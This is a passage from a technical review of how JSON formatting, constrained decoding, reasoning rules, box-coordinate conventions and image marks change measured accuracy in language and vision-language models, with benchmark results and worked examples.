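Fan also found signs of a loss in a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 harder competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON, but the difference is seven problems and could be chance. Sonnet's apparent lack of a loss is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the test with the large schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. He attributes the drop to a change in the company's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same, but he couldn't check this.

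Valid but wrong answers show up most clearly in very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple reasoning tasks, comparing a request for JSON in the prompt with constrained decoding to a schema that held only the answer. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

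Many of the right answers in the first condition came in a form that software couldn't use, so the fall in accuracy matters less than it seems to. The share of answers that were both right and usable was nearly equal in the two conditions, at 12.0% and 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with constrained decoding because it was so poor at producing JSON without it.

Ray's other main result is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid both with and without constrained decoding, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the meeting length was wrong. For example, the model wrote 180 minutes when asked for a 30-minute meeting.

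The proof shows that blocking tokens can't cause such a loss if the prompt is the same and the program allows every correct entry that the model might write, so something else must have differed. It may have been the order or spacing of the fields. Ray's scoring accepted fields in any order, but decoding software may impose one, and a different order changes what the model has already written when it reaches the length of the meeting. Ray doesn't test this, but he finds that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs ran the constrained decoding. Anyone who adopts constrained decoding should therefore measure accuracy again with the software they will use.

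*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) likewise scores the structure and content of answers separately, for five small models on 14 tasks. The paper reports that constrained decoding eliminated structural failures but left a gap in meaning that depended on model size.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Separating reasoning from formatting helps in most tests, as expected if the trouble comes from doing both in the same output. The simplest way is to have the model answer a first request that doesn't mention a format, then convert that answer into JSON in a second request. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy over a single structured answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Converted answers often scored slightly higher than the original free text, perhaps because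 a clean final answer is easier to score.

Turning on a model's built-in reasoning has a similar effect, because the model then reasons before it starts formatting its answer. The average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, but accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 72 comparisons. On writing tasks, built-in reasoning didn't make up for the loss from LaTeX formatting and sometimes increased it.

A single prompt can also ask for both stages. Fan told models to think first and then produce JSON in the same answer. This recovered about 80% of the accuracy that Haiku had lost to the large schema, and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. GPT-4o did better than it had in free text, so the two-stage instruction may have helped for reasons unrelated to formatting.

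Constrained decoding can be delayed in the same way. In an earlier paper, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model write freely until it produced a trigger token, and only then began to block tokens. The later experiments used the token that normally ends a model's answer as the trigger. When the model produces this token, the program makes it add a JSON object before stopping. This took fewer than 15 extra tokens, whereas two separate requests roughly double the text.

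The benefit of reasoning freely first varied widely between models. On Last Letter, with constrained decoding in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% when it reasoned inside JSON and 65.2% when it reasoned freely first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the scores were 88.9% and 92.8%. Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON, with 79.6% against 76.4%.

How much of this carries over to visual grounding depends on how much a model needs to reason to find the target. Written reasoning helps a great deal in mathematics, so a format that restricts it does a lot of harm. On the spatial questions that Kancheti and colleagues used, asking for reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, so a format that discourages it may do no harm. The remedy should matter most for requests that relate several objects to each other, and least for requests that simply name the target.

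A second request can extract the final number from a free-text solution to a mathematics problem, but a description in words may contain no coordinates for a box. Either the first answer has to include them, or the model must be given the image again when it writes the JSON.

### Rules on how to reason

Researchers have studied rules on content and reasoning much less than rules on format. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compares three prompts on GSM8K problems. The first is the question alone, and the second includes an instruction to think step by step. The third calls the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and gives it four rules: use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside common sense, show every step of the arithmetic, and mark the final answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with each prompt.

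| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86.0 | 88.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| Think step by step | 91.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| Step by step, with rules | 93.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 |

With the rules, the two older models were more accurate and GPT-5 was less accurate. Khan calls this the Prompting Inversion. In his account, the rules keep a weaker model from making unwarranted assumptions but make a stronger one take ordinary language too literally.

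In one problem, a party host buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. Without the rules, GPT-4o reduced the number of guests by a quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75. With the rules, it multiplied only once and got the right answer. In another problem, a seller charged $2 a cup on Monday and "the same price" on Tuesday. Under the rules, GPT-5 declined to answer because "the same price" might mean Monday's total takings.

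The evidence for the inversion is weaker than the paper's title implies. GPT-4o's gain is a difference of four problems out of 100, which could easily be chance. GPT-5's loss is better supported, with 79 errors instead of 48 on the full set. But the third prompt adds a role, a ban on common sense and an answer format together, so it is unclear which of them caused the extra errors.

Khan also sorts the errors unreliably. He marks 17 as a wrong continuation of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, but the steps between these numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next step is 5 and 17 is correct. All three models came from OpenAI, and each answered every problem once.

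Nguyen and colleagues tried a much milder rule, using constrained decoding to make models begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped in mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 6.6 points on a set of competition problems. Both studies suggest that a rule on reasoning helps when it prevents a mistake the model would otherwise make. A rule written for one model is worth retesting or dropping when a newer model replaces that one.

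### Strict rules for the brain scan

A strict version of the request for the brain scan, which is again 512 pixels on each side, might be:

> Mark every area of this scan that looks abnormal. Do not mark normal anatomy. Report at most three areas. Give all coordinates as whole numbers from 0 to 511. Answer only with a JSON list that has one entry per area: {"box": [x1, y1, x2, y2], "label": "what it is"}. If no area looks abnormal, answer with [].

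The rule against normal anatomy should prevent some false alarms, such as boxes around the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain. But disease can enlarge those spaces, and a model that applies the rule literally may leave them out. The limit of three areas does no harm on a scan with one lesion, but if there are four, the model can find at most three, so its average precision can't exceed 0.75.

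The empty list replaces the word "none" from the plain request. This change is essential with constrained decoding, because a bare "none" is not valid JSON. A program that allows only JSON would block it, so the model could not give the requested answer for a healthy scan. The same problem arises if the schema requires at least one entry, because the model then has to output a box for every healthy scan, even when it would otherwise report nothing wrong.

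Constrained decoding can also keep coordinates within the image's range, but this may hide mistakes. Suppose a model gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and would write 640, but the image's maximum coordinate is 511. The decoder allows 6 and then 4 but blocks the 0, so the answer contains 64, which is within range but badly wrong. Without the constraint, the developer would have seen that 640 was outside the image and noticed the mistake.

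A developer can find out which part of the set-up matters by running the plain request with and without constrained decoding, then adding the rules one at a time. Accuracy should be calculated over all scans, including those with unreadable answers. Suppose each test scan has one lesion, and the model gives readable answers for 80% of the scans. Half of those answers are right, so its accuracy over all scans is 40%. Constrained decoding makes the other 20% readable, but only a quarter of those answers are right. Accuracy over all scans rises to 45%, even though accuracy among readable answers falls from 50% to 45%.

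Constrained decoding can raise the number of lesions a model finds and still lower its mean average precision (mAP). An unreadable answer adds no boxes, but if the constraint makes it readable and it is wrong, it adds a false one. Evaluators rank the boxes from all scans together by confidence, so a false box with high confidence can rank above correct boxes from other scans and lower the precision calculated at those boxes.

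## How the format of a box changes the measured accuracy

Asking a model for a box as "corner, width and height" can cut its measured accuracy to almost nothing. The scoring program converts the four numbers back into a rectangle, and it recovers the model's box only if it reads them in the convention the model used. Constrained decoding can guarantee valid JSON, but not that the model and the program use the same convention.

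### Several ways to write one box

The examples so far use the two-corner format (xyxy). The corner-with-size format (xywh) gives the top-left corner, then the width and height. The centre-with-size format (cxcywh) gives the centre, then the width and height. A square from (100, 100) to (200, 200) is [100, 100, 200, 200] in xyxy, [100, 100, 100, 100] in xywh and [150, 150, 100, 100] in cxcywh. Some models put y before x.

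The units vary as well. *GutenOCR* (2026), which describes a model for reading documents, uses whole pixels. Other models use a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image. *Knowledge to Sight* (2025), a paper on locating abnormalities in medical images, gives the conversion for Qwen2-VL. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high,

new x = x / W × 1000 and new y = y / H × 1000.

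*WADE* (2026), a benchmark for spotting floating waste, combines this grid with y-first order.

*ExpVG* (2025) notes that benchmark datasets use the corner-with-size format by default, whereas models that write coordinates as text generally use two corners. It compared three formats for training such models, and two corners had the best average rank. This result is useful for training a model, but a developer who only writes prompts has to use the format the model learned.

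The model can also return its answer as plain text or as JSON, and in JSON the box needs a key, such as "bbox_2d", "box_2d" or "bbox". These keys mean the same thing to a person, but a program written to read one key will miss a box stored under another.

### Correct boxes that score as wrong

Suppose the box around the lesion on the brain scan has corners at (100, 100) and (200, 200), and the prompt asks for one corner plus a width and height. The model learned to write two corners, so it answers [100, 100, 200, 200]. The program reads the last two numbers as a width and height of 200 and draws a box from (100, 100) to (300, 300). This box covers 40,000 square pixels, including the lesion's 10,000, so the IoU is 0.25 and the answer counts as wrong even though the model located the lesion perfectly.

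The damage depends on where the object is. The misread box starts at the correct corner (x₁, y₁), but it is x₂ wide and y₂ high. If the object's true width and height are w and h,

IoU = (w / x₂) × (h / y₂).

Suppose a model gives a box as its top-left and bottom-right corners, but the scoring program reads the last two numbers as width and height. The program then makes the box too wide by the object's distance from the left edge of the image, and too tall by its distance from the top. A large object near the top left can still pass at an intersection-over-union (IoU) threshold of 0.5, while a small one far from that corner scores close to zero. If the program also reads the first two numbers as the box's centre, it centres the box on the object's top-left corner. The IoU then can't exceed 0.25, so every correct box fails.

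Confusing the units is usually worse. On a scan 512 pixels wide and high, the same lesion's box is [195, 195, 390, 390] on the 0-to-1,000 grid. If those coordinates are read as pixels, the resulting box overlaps the lesion's true box by 25 square pixels. The two boxes together cover 48,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.0005.

The mistake is harder to notice when the image is about 1,000 pixels wide, because the two scales nearly agree. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, an object at [100, 100, 200, 200] still scores 0.85 after the misreading, but one at [800, 800, 900, 900] scores 0.46. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model is bad at finding objects in the lower right.

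### How FindIt looks for each model's best format

*FindIt* (2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. Its four families of tasks are detecting objects by category, finding what a phrase describes, finding one particular object shown in a second photograph, and doing such searches across several video frames. It covers six open models and three closed ones.

Its prompts ask for boxes in seven formats: two corners, one corner and the size, each of those two with y before x, the centre and the size, all four corners, and all four corners with labels. Some prompts ask for plain text and others for JSON, with varying keys. One more prompt doesn't specify a format.

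*FindIt* searches for a model's best format in three stages. It first tests the box formats on Pascal VOC, an old set of photographs with 20 everyday categories. It then tries different keys with the best JSON box format. Finally, it runs the best text prompt, the best JSON prompt and the prompt without a format on the full data, and reports the one with the highest average F1 for each family of tasks.

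Choosing a format for each model is fairer than using one fixed format. However, small differences in the first two stages mean little, because those stages use only 50 requests per combination for open models and 20 for closed ones. The third stage picks the winner using the same requests on which it reports results, which slightly inflates every model's measured accuracy.

*FindIt* also measures format adherence, the share of answers that a program can read in the requested format, whether or not the boxes are right. It scores an unreadable answer as an empty list, so every object the model should have found counts as missed. But if nothing in the image matches the request, an unreadable answer scores the same as a correct "none", because neither adds a false box. *WADE* also counts unreadable answers as failures, while *GutenOCR* first tries to repair broken JSON.

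### Right syntax, wrong numbers

The table shows F1 on the Pascal VOC sample when the prompt asked for JSON in each of four box formats and the program assumed the answers used the requested format. The last column gives the range of format adherence across the four formats.

| Model | Two corners | Corner with size | Two corners, y first | Centre with size | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
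| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 96–98% |
| InternVL3-8B | 80.2 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 5.8 | 76.1 | 2.2 | 75–85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.6 | 40.4 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 100% |

The first three models each do well in one format and badly in the other three, although most of their answers are readable in all four. They appear to comply because they return four numbers in valid JSON, but the numbers usually follow the format used in training. The zeros for centre-with-size match the arithmetic above for corners misread as a centre and a size. Large objects near the top left may explain why corner-with-size scores a little above zero.

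*FindIt* tested this explanation by rereading the same answers as corner coordinates. When the prompt asked for a box's centre and size, Qwen3-VL's F1 was 0.0 if its numbers were read that way and 75.4 if they were read as two corners, which is about what it scored when the prompt asked for corners. The same change raised InternVL3's F1 from 0.0 to 79.0. Most of the open models still scored zero after a line defining the four numbers was added to the prompt.

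GPT-5.4 evidently converts between formats, but its best score is well below those of the other three. A benchmark that accepted only x-first corners in JSON would rank GPT-5.4 far above Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one that accepted only y-first corners would reverse the order. This casts some doubt on published rankings. Gao and colleagues report an average accuracy of only 9.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RefBench-PRO's descriptions of objects that are present. A mismatch in coordinates may have contributed to this low score, although their test is also harder and their measure stricter.

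The box format also shifts scores by smaller amounts, which are easy to mistake for a real effect. On the RefCOCO family, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 was 83.3 when the prompt stated no format and 72.4 when it asked for two corners in JSON. Such differences could partly explain why papers report different scores for this model.

Writing boxes in JSON often raises measured accuracy, in contrast to the format tax on mathematics. When each detection request asked for one category, Qwen3-VL averaged 66.0 in JSON and 56.9 in plain text. GLM-4.6V's F1 on the RefCOCO family was 84.3 in plain text and 2.5 in JSON, but most of that loss may come from the scoring program. The model's JSON responses contained several blocks, with a plain list in the first and JSON in the others, and the program read only the first.

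Small details of the text around the coordinates can have equally large effects. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-9B followed the requested format 100% of the time when the prompt asked for the key "bbox_2d" and 0% of the time for every other key tested, probably because it kept using "bbox_2d". When a request names several categories, the program that reads the answers can also attach correct boxes to the wrong labels. In one such test, Qwen3-VL answered in JSON, and its F1 rose from 0.0 to 79.4 once the program parsed the answers as JSON.

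### Thinking and readable answers

In detection with one category per request, Qwen3.5-9B's average format adherence was 98.4% without thinking and 88.5% with it. *FindIt* reports each version of the model in its own best format, so the two figures come from different prompts. The prompt used without thinking asked for two corners in JSON, and the one used with thinking stated no format.

When the prompt asked for two corners in JSON in both modes, adherence to the format was 98.4% without thinking and 87.9% with it, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain the gap. The gap was wider on a harder set where each request named several categories, with adherence of 86.9% without thinking and 50.4% with it. *FindIt* doesn't explain why. The thinking may have used up the space for the answer, or the model may have returned to a looser style after writing at length.

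Thinking did not lower F1 on the single-category tests, however. In the same JSON format, the average was 62.2 without thinking and 63.0 with it, even though about one answer in eight with thinking was unreadable and counted as empty. Thinking therefore seems to have improved the choice of boxes but made more answers unreadable, which left F1 almost unchanged. Retrying when an answer is unreadable might recover some of that loss.

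### When the object is not there

A prompt that says "return the box" leaves no valid answer when nothing matches, as does a schema that requires at least one entry. One of *GutenOCR*'s prompts for finding a string on a page avoids this by adding "If there are no matches, return []." Prompts need such a line, but models often ignore it.

Models draw boxes for absent objects because their training favors a box over "none", according to *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the object is absent with probability p, and the model's box would be right with probability q if the object were present. A box is then right with probability (1 − p) × q, and "none" is right with probability p. If q is 0.7, "none" is the better answer once p exceeds 0.41. But if every training example contains its target, p is 0 and even a random box is more likely to be right than "none".

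Their training prompt told the model to answer "There are none" if the object did not exist, but they found that explicit instructions like this did not get the untrained model to refuse. On FineCops-Ref, a set of photographs with deliberately misleading descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 5.3% of the descriptions that matched nothing. The newer Qwen3-VL-4B rejected 58.3%, and the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B rejected 51.6%, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

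The result also depends heavily on how subtle the mismatch is. For RefBench-PRO's absent targets, Gao and colleagues changed one detail in the description of a real object, such as red to green or "cup" to "mug". An answer counts as correct if it contains no box or states that the target is missing. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered correctly for 23.6% of the descriptions and the older Qwen2-VL-7B for 28.5%, compared with the 3.1% reported earlier for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

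*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a harder test of 201 long descriptions that contain small errors. With thinking switched off where possible, 16 of 25 models rejected none of the descriptions, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 7%. Qwen3-VL-4B, which did fairly well on FineCops-Ref, scored 0%.

Every model tested with thinking rejected at least a few descriptions that matched nothing in the image. One example described a boy in a long-sleeved shirt and black trousers, but the only similar boy wore short sleeves and blue shorts. In one attempt, Qwen3-VL-235B identified both differences and correctly gave no box. In another, it identified them again but concluded that the description might be mistaken and boxed the boy anyway. A prompt with instructions for partial matches might therefore help more than general permission to answer "none", but none of these studies tested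 one.

A high rejection rate is not enough by itself, because a model that always answers "none" gets 100%. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the standard way on examples with and without a target, it rejected 95.4% of the absent objects, but its accuracy on objects that were present fell from 73.6% to 30.1%. With their own training method, the model rejected 61.1% of absent objects and had 69.6% accuracy on present ones. A prompt that pushes hard for "none" could also reduce accuracy on present objects, so a developer needs both numbers.

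### Explicit and terse requests

Some models need a prompt that explicitly asks for a box. *Teaching VLMs to Localize Specific Objects from In-context Examples* (Doveh, Shabtay and colleagues, 2025) gave models one or more example images with the object's box, then asked them to locate the same object in a new image. The shortest prompt was the object's name between two tags, a format the models had seen in training. Three longer prompts asked for a bounding box and specified the order of the coordinates.

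Averaged over three datasets, Qwen2-VL-72B's IoU rose from 7.7 out of 100 with the terse prompt to 34.2 with the best explicit one, and InternVL2-76B's rose from 29.5 to 41.3. Scores were lower with the terse prompt mainly because the models often returned a caption instead of coordinates. GPT-4o's IoU rose from 18.2 to 27.6 when its prompt specified the format and forbade any other text.

The explicit prompts did not always help. On the PDM dataset, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 33.7 with one example and the terse prompt, but between 16.9 and 21.2 with the explicit prompts. The longest prompt, which told the model to take its time and draw the box tightly, was not the best on average for either open model. Stating the task and the format seems to have been enough. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well return a box without such help.

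### Telling a format error from a localisation error

The first step is to save the model's raw answers and look at the ones the parser could not read. If the cause is a code fence, an unexpected key or extra text, changing the parser fixes the problem without a new prompt. Low format adherence suggests this kind of error, but high adherence rules out few errors, as the Qwen3-VL results show.

Next, the developer can draw some of the boxes on their images. Boxes that start at the correct corner but are too large suggest that the program has read the opposite corner's coordinates as a width and height. An offset that grows towards the lower right suggests the wrong scale, either because the model gave coordinates on a grid or because software shrank the image first. *FindIt* notes that OpenAI's system reduces a photograph of 4,096 by 3,072 pixels to about half that width and height, and that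 GPT-5.4's coordinates refer to the smaller version.

Swapping x and y leaves the lesion box in the running example, [100, 100, 200, 200], unchanged, so testing on that image cannot reveal the error. A lesion at [300, 100, 400, 200] would reveal it, because the swapped box has an IoU of 0 with the original. An image that is not square also helps to distinguish a wrong scale from a wrong coordinate order.

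The most informative check is to score the same saved answers under every plausible box format, which requires no further model calls. If one format raises the score sharply across many images, the original problem was the format. The developer should choose that format on a development set and apply it to every test image. Choosing the best format separately for each image would inflate the score, because it would use the correct answers to pick the boxes.

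When asked to find a particular object in *FindIt*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched between x-first and y-first coordinates from one request to the next, so no fixed rule could be used to interpret its answers. Asking for named fields, such as "left" and "top", might prevent this, though it needs testing on the model in question. If the drawn boxes sit on the wrong objects however the coordinates are interpreted, the model has failed to locate the target, and changing the format is unlikely to help.

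## Marking the image and checking candidate regions

Marking the image means drawing on it before giving it to the VLM, for instance by adding numbers, circles, lines, a grid or the written instruction. Checking candidate regions replaces the question "where is it?" with several easier ones. A detector or the VLM proposes regions, a program crops or highlights each one, and the VLM accepts or rejects it. Many methods do both, because the VLM needs a mark to identify the region it is judging.

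### Naming a mark instead of writing coordinates

Suppose a program puts a number on every object in a photograph and stores a box for each. The VLM only has to answer "7", and the program looks up the box. The model no longer has to get twelve digits right, and it can't confuse the order or the units of the coordinates. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = P(a mark fits the target) × P(the model names that mark, given that one fits).

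The first factor depends on whatever placed the marks, so no prompt can raise it. Giving the wrong mark number also causes a larger error than getting the last digit of a coordinate wrong, because it returns the box of a different object.

Set-of-Mark, one of two methods from 2023 that made this approach popular, uses a segmentation model to divide an image into regions and then labels each region. Several web-browsing agents adopted it, but *Chain-of-Ground* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it works only as well as the segmentation does. *DetToolChain* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) objects that it only chooses among regions that another model has already found.

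The other method draws a red circle around one candidate at a time, and CLIP scores how well each marked image fits the description. It averages 53.9% on the RefCOCO family in a comparison from *Connecting the Dots* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

### Numbered bands across the image

A mark can also help without identifying an object. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four bands from top to bottom, and told the model to scan the image in sequence, following the lines. This method is now known as VISER.

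On flat drawings of coloured shapes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 38.8% on counting and from 43.0% to 52.5% on spatial relations. Its score for detecting whether a given shape was present among distractors rose from 0.48 to 0.73. This score combines accuracy on images with and without the shape, so always answering "no" gives zero.

Izadi and colleagues attribute the original errors to what psychologists call the binding problem. A model shown a red square and a blue circle, for example, has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that VLMs do this with internal indices based on position, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. Numbered bands might support such an index. In a smaller counting test, GPT-4o scored 16.9% on unmarked images, 19.1% with unnumbered lines and 31.6% with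 numbered bands. A full grid gave only 17.4% and made the model's descriptions of the scene less accurate.

In Izadi and colleagues' tests, a text prompt sometimes helped a good deal but was less dependable than the lines. On flat drawings, "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4o's search score from 0.50 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for the lines, and produced about half of the lines' gain in counting. On three-dimensional scenes, it cut counting accuracy from 15% to 5%, while the lines raised it to 31%. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that text alone is not enough.

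Results on photographs were weaker. GPT-4o improved from 69.4% to 77.4% on spatial questions, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 80.1% to 77.0% on spatial questions and from 18.9% to 17.3% on counting. None of the tasks required the models to produce a bounding box.

### Writing the instruction into the picture

*Cure or Poison?* (2025) moved the instruction into the image, so that the model received everything through its visual encoder. Qwen2.5-VL consistently did better and invented fewer details, but two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, did significantly worse.

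The paper suggests that the older models, whose encoders come from CLIP, pay too much attention to the part of the image containing the text. In Qwen2.5-VL, embedding the instruction in the image seems to bring the model's internal representations of text and image closer together. Earlier work found a similar divide between models. GPT-4V handled printed instructions well in preliminary tests for *Text as Images* (2023), but in a later version of the paper, Li et al. (2024) report that open models did markedly worse with them than with ordinary text.

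Embedding text in the image creates an extra risk for visual grounding because it can shift the box coordinates. If a program adds the instruction in a strip 40 pixels high above the image, everything else moves down by 40 pixels. A box that perfectly fits an object 100 pixels high in the enlarged image then has an IoU of only 0.43 with the true box, unless the program subtracts the strip's height from the box's vertical coordinates.

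### Grids and axes for finding screen elements

Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, tested marks on clicking the right part of a screen, a task that does require a location. They first measured where a model's attention peaked when it read the instruction. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the peak fell inside the target for 27.6% of requests on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of 1,272 requests about ordinary screens. The coordinates the model wrote were right for only 7.9%. They chose the layer by trial, which may inflate the first figure, but the gap suggests that the model had information about the location that it failed to express as coordinates.

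They then tried three kinds of mark:

- Coordinate Scaffold overlays an 8 × 8 pattern of dots, each labelled with its coordinates, and tells the model to find the dots nearest to each key object.
- Axis-Grid Scaffold adds a grid with lines 100 units apart and a scale along all four edges.
- Mark-Grid Scaffold divides the screen into 64 numbered cells. The model names the leftmost, topmost, rightmost and bottommost cells that contain the target. A program enlarges that area and puts a new 8 × 8 grid on it, and the model names four cells again. The program calculates the final position from the centres of those cells.

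They compared these methods on six models and four benchmarks. They used a seventh model, SigLip, only for the attention test because it can't generate answers. The table shows the percentage of correct clicks on ScreenSpot-v2.

| Model | No marks | Coordinate Scaffold | Axis-Grid | Mark-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.7 | 18.8 | 21.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7 | 35.3 | 56.4 | 72.1 |
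| GPT-4o | 20.8 | 24.6 | 47.6 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.8 | 34.5 | 50.2 | 67.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.9 | 15.6 | 25.8 | 33.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.4 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 22.6 |

Mark-Grid also did best with every model on the other three benchmarks. The weaker marks did not always help. On UI-I2E-Bench, Coordinate Scaffold lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 15.2% to 12.1%.

The score of 11.7% is implausibly low for a model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and I suspect a mismatch in the coordinate format. The prompts with marks that ask for coordinates specify x first, but in *FindIt* the related Gemini 2.5 Flash did well only with y first. If Gemini 3.1 Pro also tends to give y first, a scoring program would count many of its correct clicks as wrong. Numbered cells avoid this problem, so part of the jump to 95.2% may come from fixing the format. Rescoring the saved answers with x and y swapped would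 help test this, but Li, Shao and colleagues don't report doing so.

Mark-Grid also enlarges part of the screen, which the other two methods don't do. So the comparison doesn't show how much of Mark-Grid's advantage comes from the numbered cells and how much from the zoom.

### Letting the model choose its tools

DetToolChain (2024) gives GPT-4V or Gemini a set of tools and lets the model choose which to use. The tools can overlay rulers or a compass, split or enlarge the image, or draw the model's current boxes on it. The method also prompts the model to diagnose what makes the image difficult or to check its own boxes. The process repeats until the model declares its answer final. There is no separate detector, so the model has to produce the coordinates itself.

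With this method, GPT-4V's accuracy on RefCOCO rose from 25.5% to 70.0%. On COCO, a standard set of photographs for object detection, it found more objects than Faster R-CNN, an older trained detector, but drew looser boxes. Its average precision at an IoU of 0.50 rose from 1.4 to 64.8, compared with 58.4 for Faster R-CNN, but at 0.75 it reached only 31.5, compared with 39.1.

In separate tests, the tools helped with different kinds of images. For images with a single object, GPT-4V's mean IoU was 0.23 with a basic prompt, 0.25 with a step-by-step prompt and 0.52 with rulers. For small objects, rulers raised it only from 0.16 to 0.22, while splitting and enlarging the image raised it to 0.46. Rulers may help partly by showing the model which scale to use, which would again be fixing the format. GPT-4V is now obsolete, and newer models that already write usable coordinates have less to gain.

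### Marks that hide or mislead

Marking an image can help only if the model interprets the mark correctly. *VP-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models with 38,932 multiple-choice questions about marked images. The main test asked whether a mark was present, how many there were, where they were and what they referred to. Models averaged 87.5% on this test when the marks were boxes and 67.2% when they were points. Most models did best with a colour that contrasted with the background and a thin or medium line.

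Describing the mark's appearance in the prompt often makes a large difference. It raised InternVL3-78B's accuracy on shaded areas from 50.8% to 80.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 41.4% to 68.7%. But it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on point marks by 3 percentage points, so the description also needs testing.

The mark that a model reads best isn't always the best one for the task. Xu and colleagues compared the mark GPT-4o reads best with one drawn at random from the marks that models in general read best. GPT-4o's best-read mark did 6.4 points better on medical images but 10.9 points worse on street scenes. Knowledge of the subject also limits what any mark can do, since a box around a patch of tissue shows the model where to look but not how to recognize disease. With each model's best-read mark, average accuracy was 93.2% on screen elements and 37.4% on medical images.

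Marks also cover part of the image. A printed number can hide a small lesion completely, and a grid line can look like an edge. Sending an unmarked copy alongside the marked one is a simple precaution, but the model then has to process two images.

### Looking again at the first answer

Chain-of-Ground uses a model's own first answer as the mark. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark of professional software, it works as follows:

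1. A VLM receives the screenshot and the instruction, and predicts a point.
2. A program draws a solid red circle with a radius of 100 pixels at that point. A VLM sees the marked screenshot with the same instruction and predicts again.
3. In the three-step version, the program marks the new point with a blue square 100 pixels wide, and a VLM gives the final answer.

The whole screen stays visible, so the model can abandon a bad first guess. A method that crops to the first guess can't recover if the target lies outside the crop. The steps can also use different models.

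| Models, in order | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B twice | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, then Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B three times | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B three times | 67.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-235B, Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.4 |

Li, Yu and colleagues speculate that different models compensate for each other's weaknesses, but the evidence is thin. Their best mixture got about 14 more of 1,581 requests right than three passes of Qwen3-VL-32B, and it was the best of eight combinations they tried on those same requests. The gain from a second pass is better supported because it also appears on their set of 420 photographs of industrial control panels, where Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 81.2% to 87.9%.

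Drawing the first guess on the image worked slightly better than stating its coordinates in the prompt (65.8% versus 64.3%). The "no feedback" figure is the score after one step. Asking the model twice without showing it the first answer might produce part of the gain, but this is untested.

### One true-or-false question per candidate

Hu and Liu, in *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, a 2026 paper, take the job of drawing boxes away from the VLM. Their method for finding a described object has four steps:

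1. The VLM reads the description and names a broad category, such as "person".
2. YOLO-World, a separate detector, draws a box around everything in that category.
3. For each box, the VLM sees the image with only that box drawn on it, and answers True or False to whether the object matches the description.
4. If exactly one answer is True, that box is the result. If several are True, the VLM chooses among those. If none is True, it chooses among all the boxes.

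On RefCOCO, GPT-4o's accuracy was 8.4% when it wrote coordinates directly, 62.1% when it chose from all the detector's boxes at once, and 71.7% when it answered separate true-or-false questions. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the detector. The true-or-false questions add nearly 10 points, while voting over three multiple-choice answers adds only 1.5. With GPT-5, the full method reached 79.3%.

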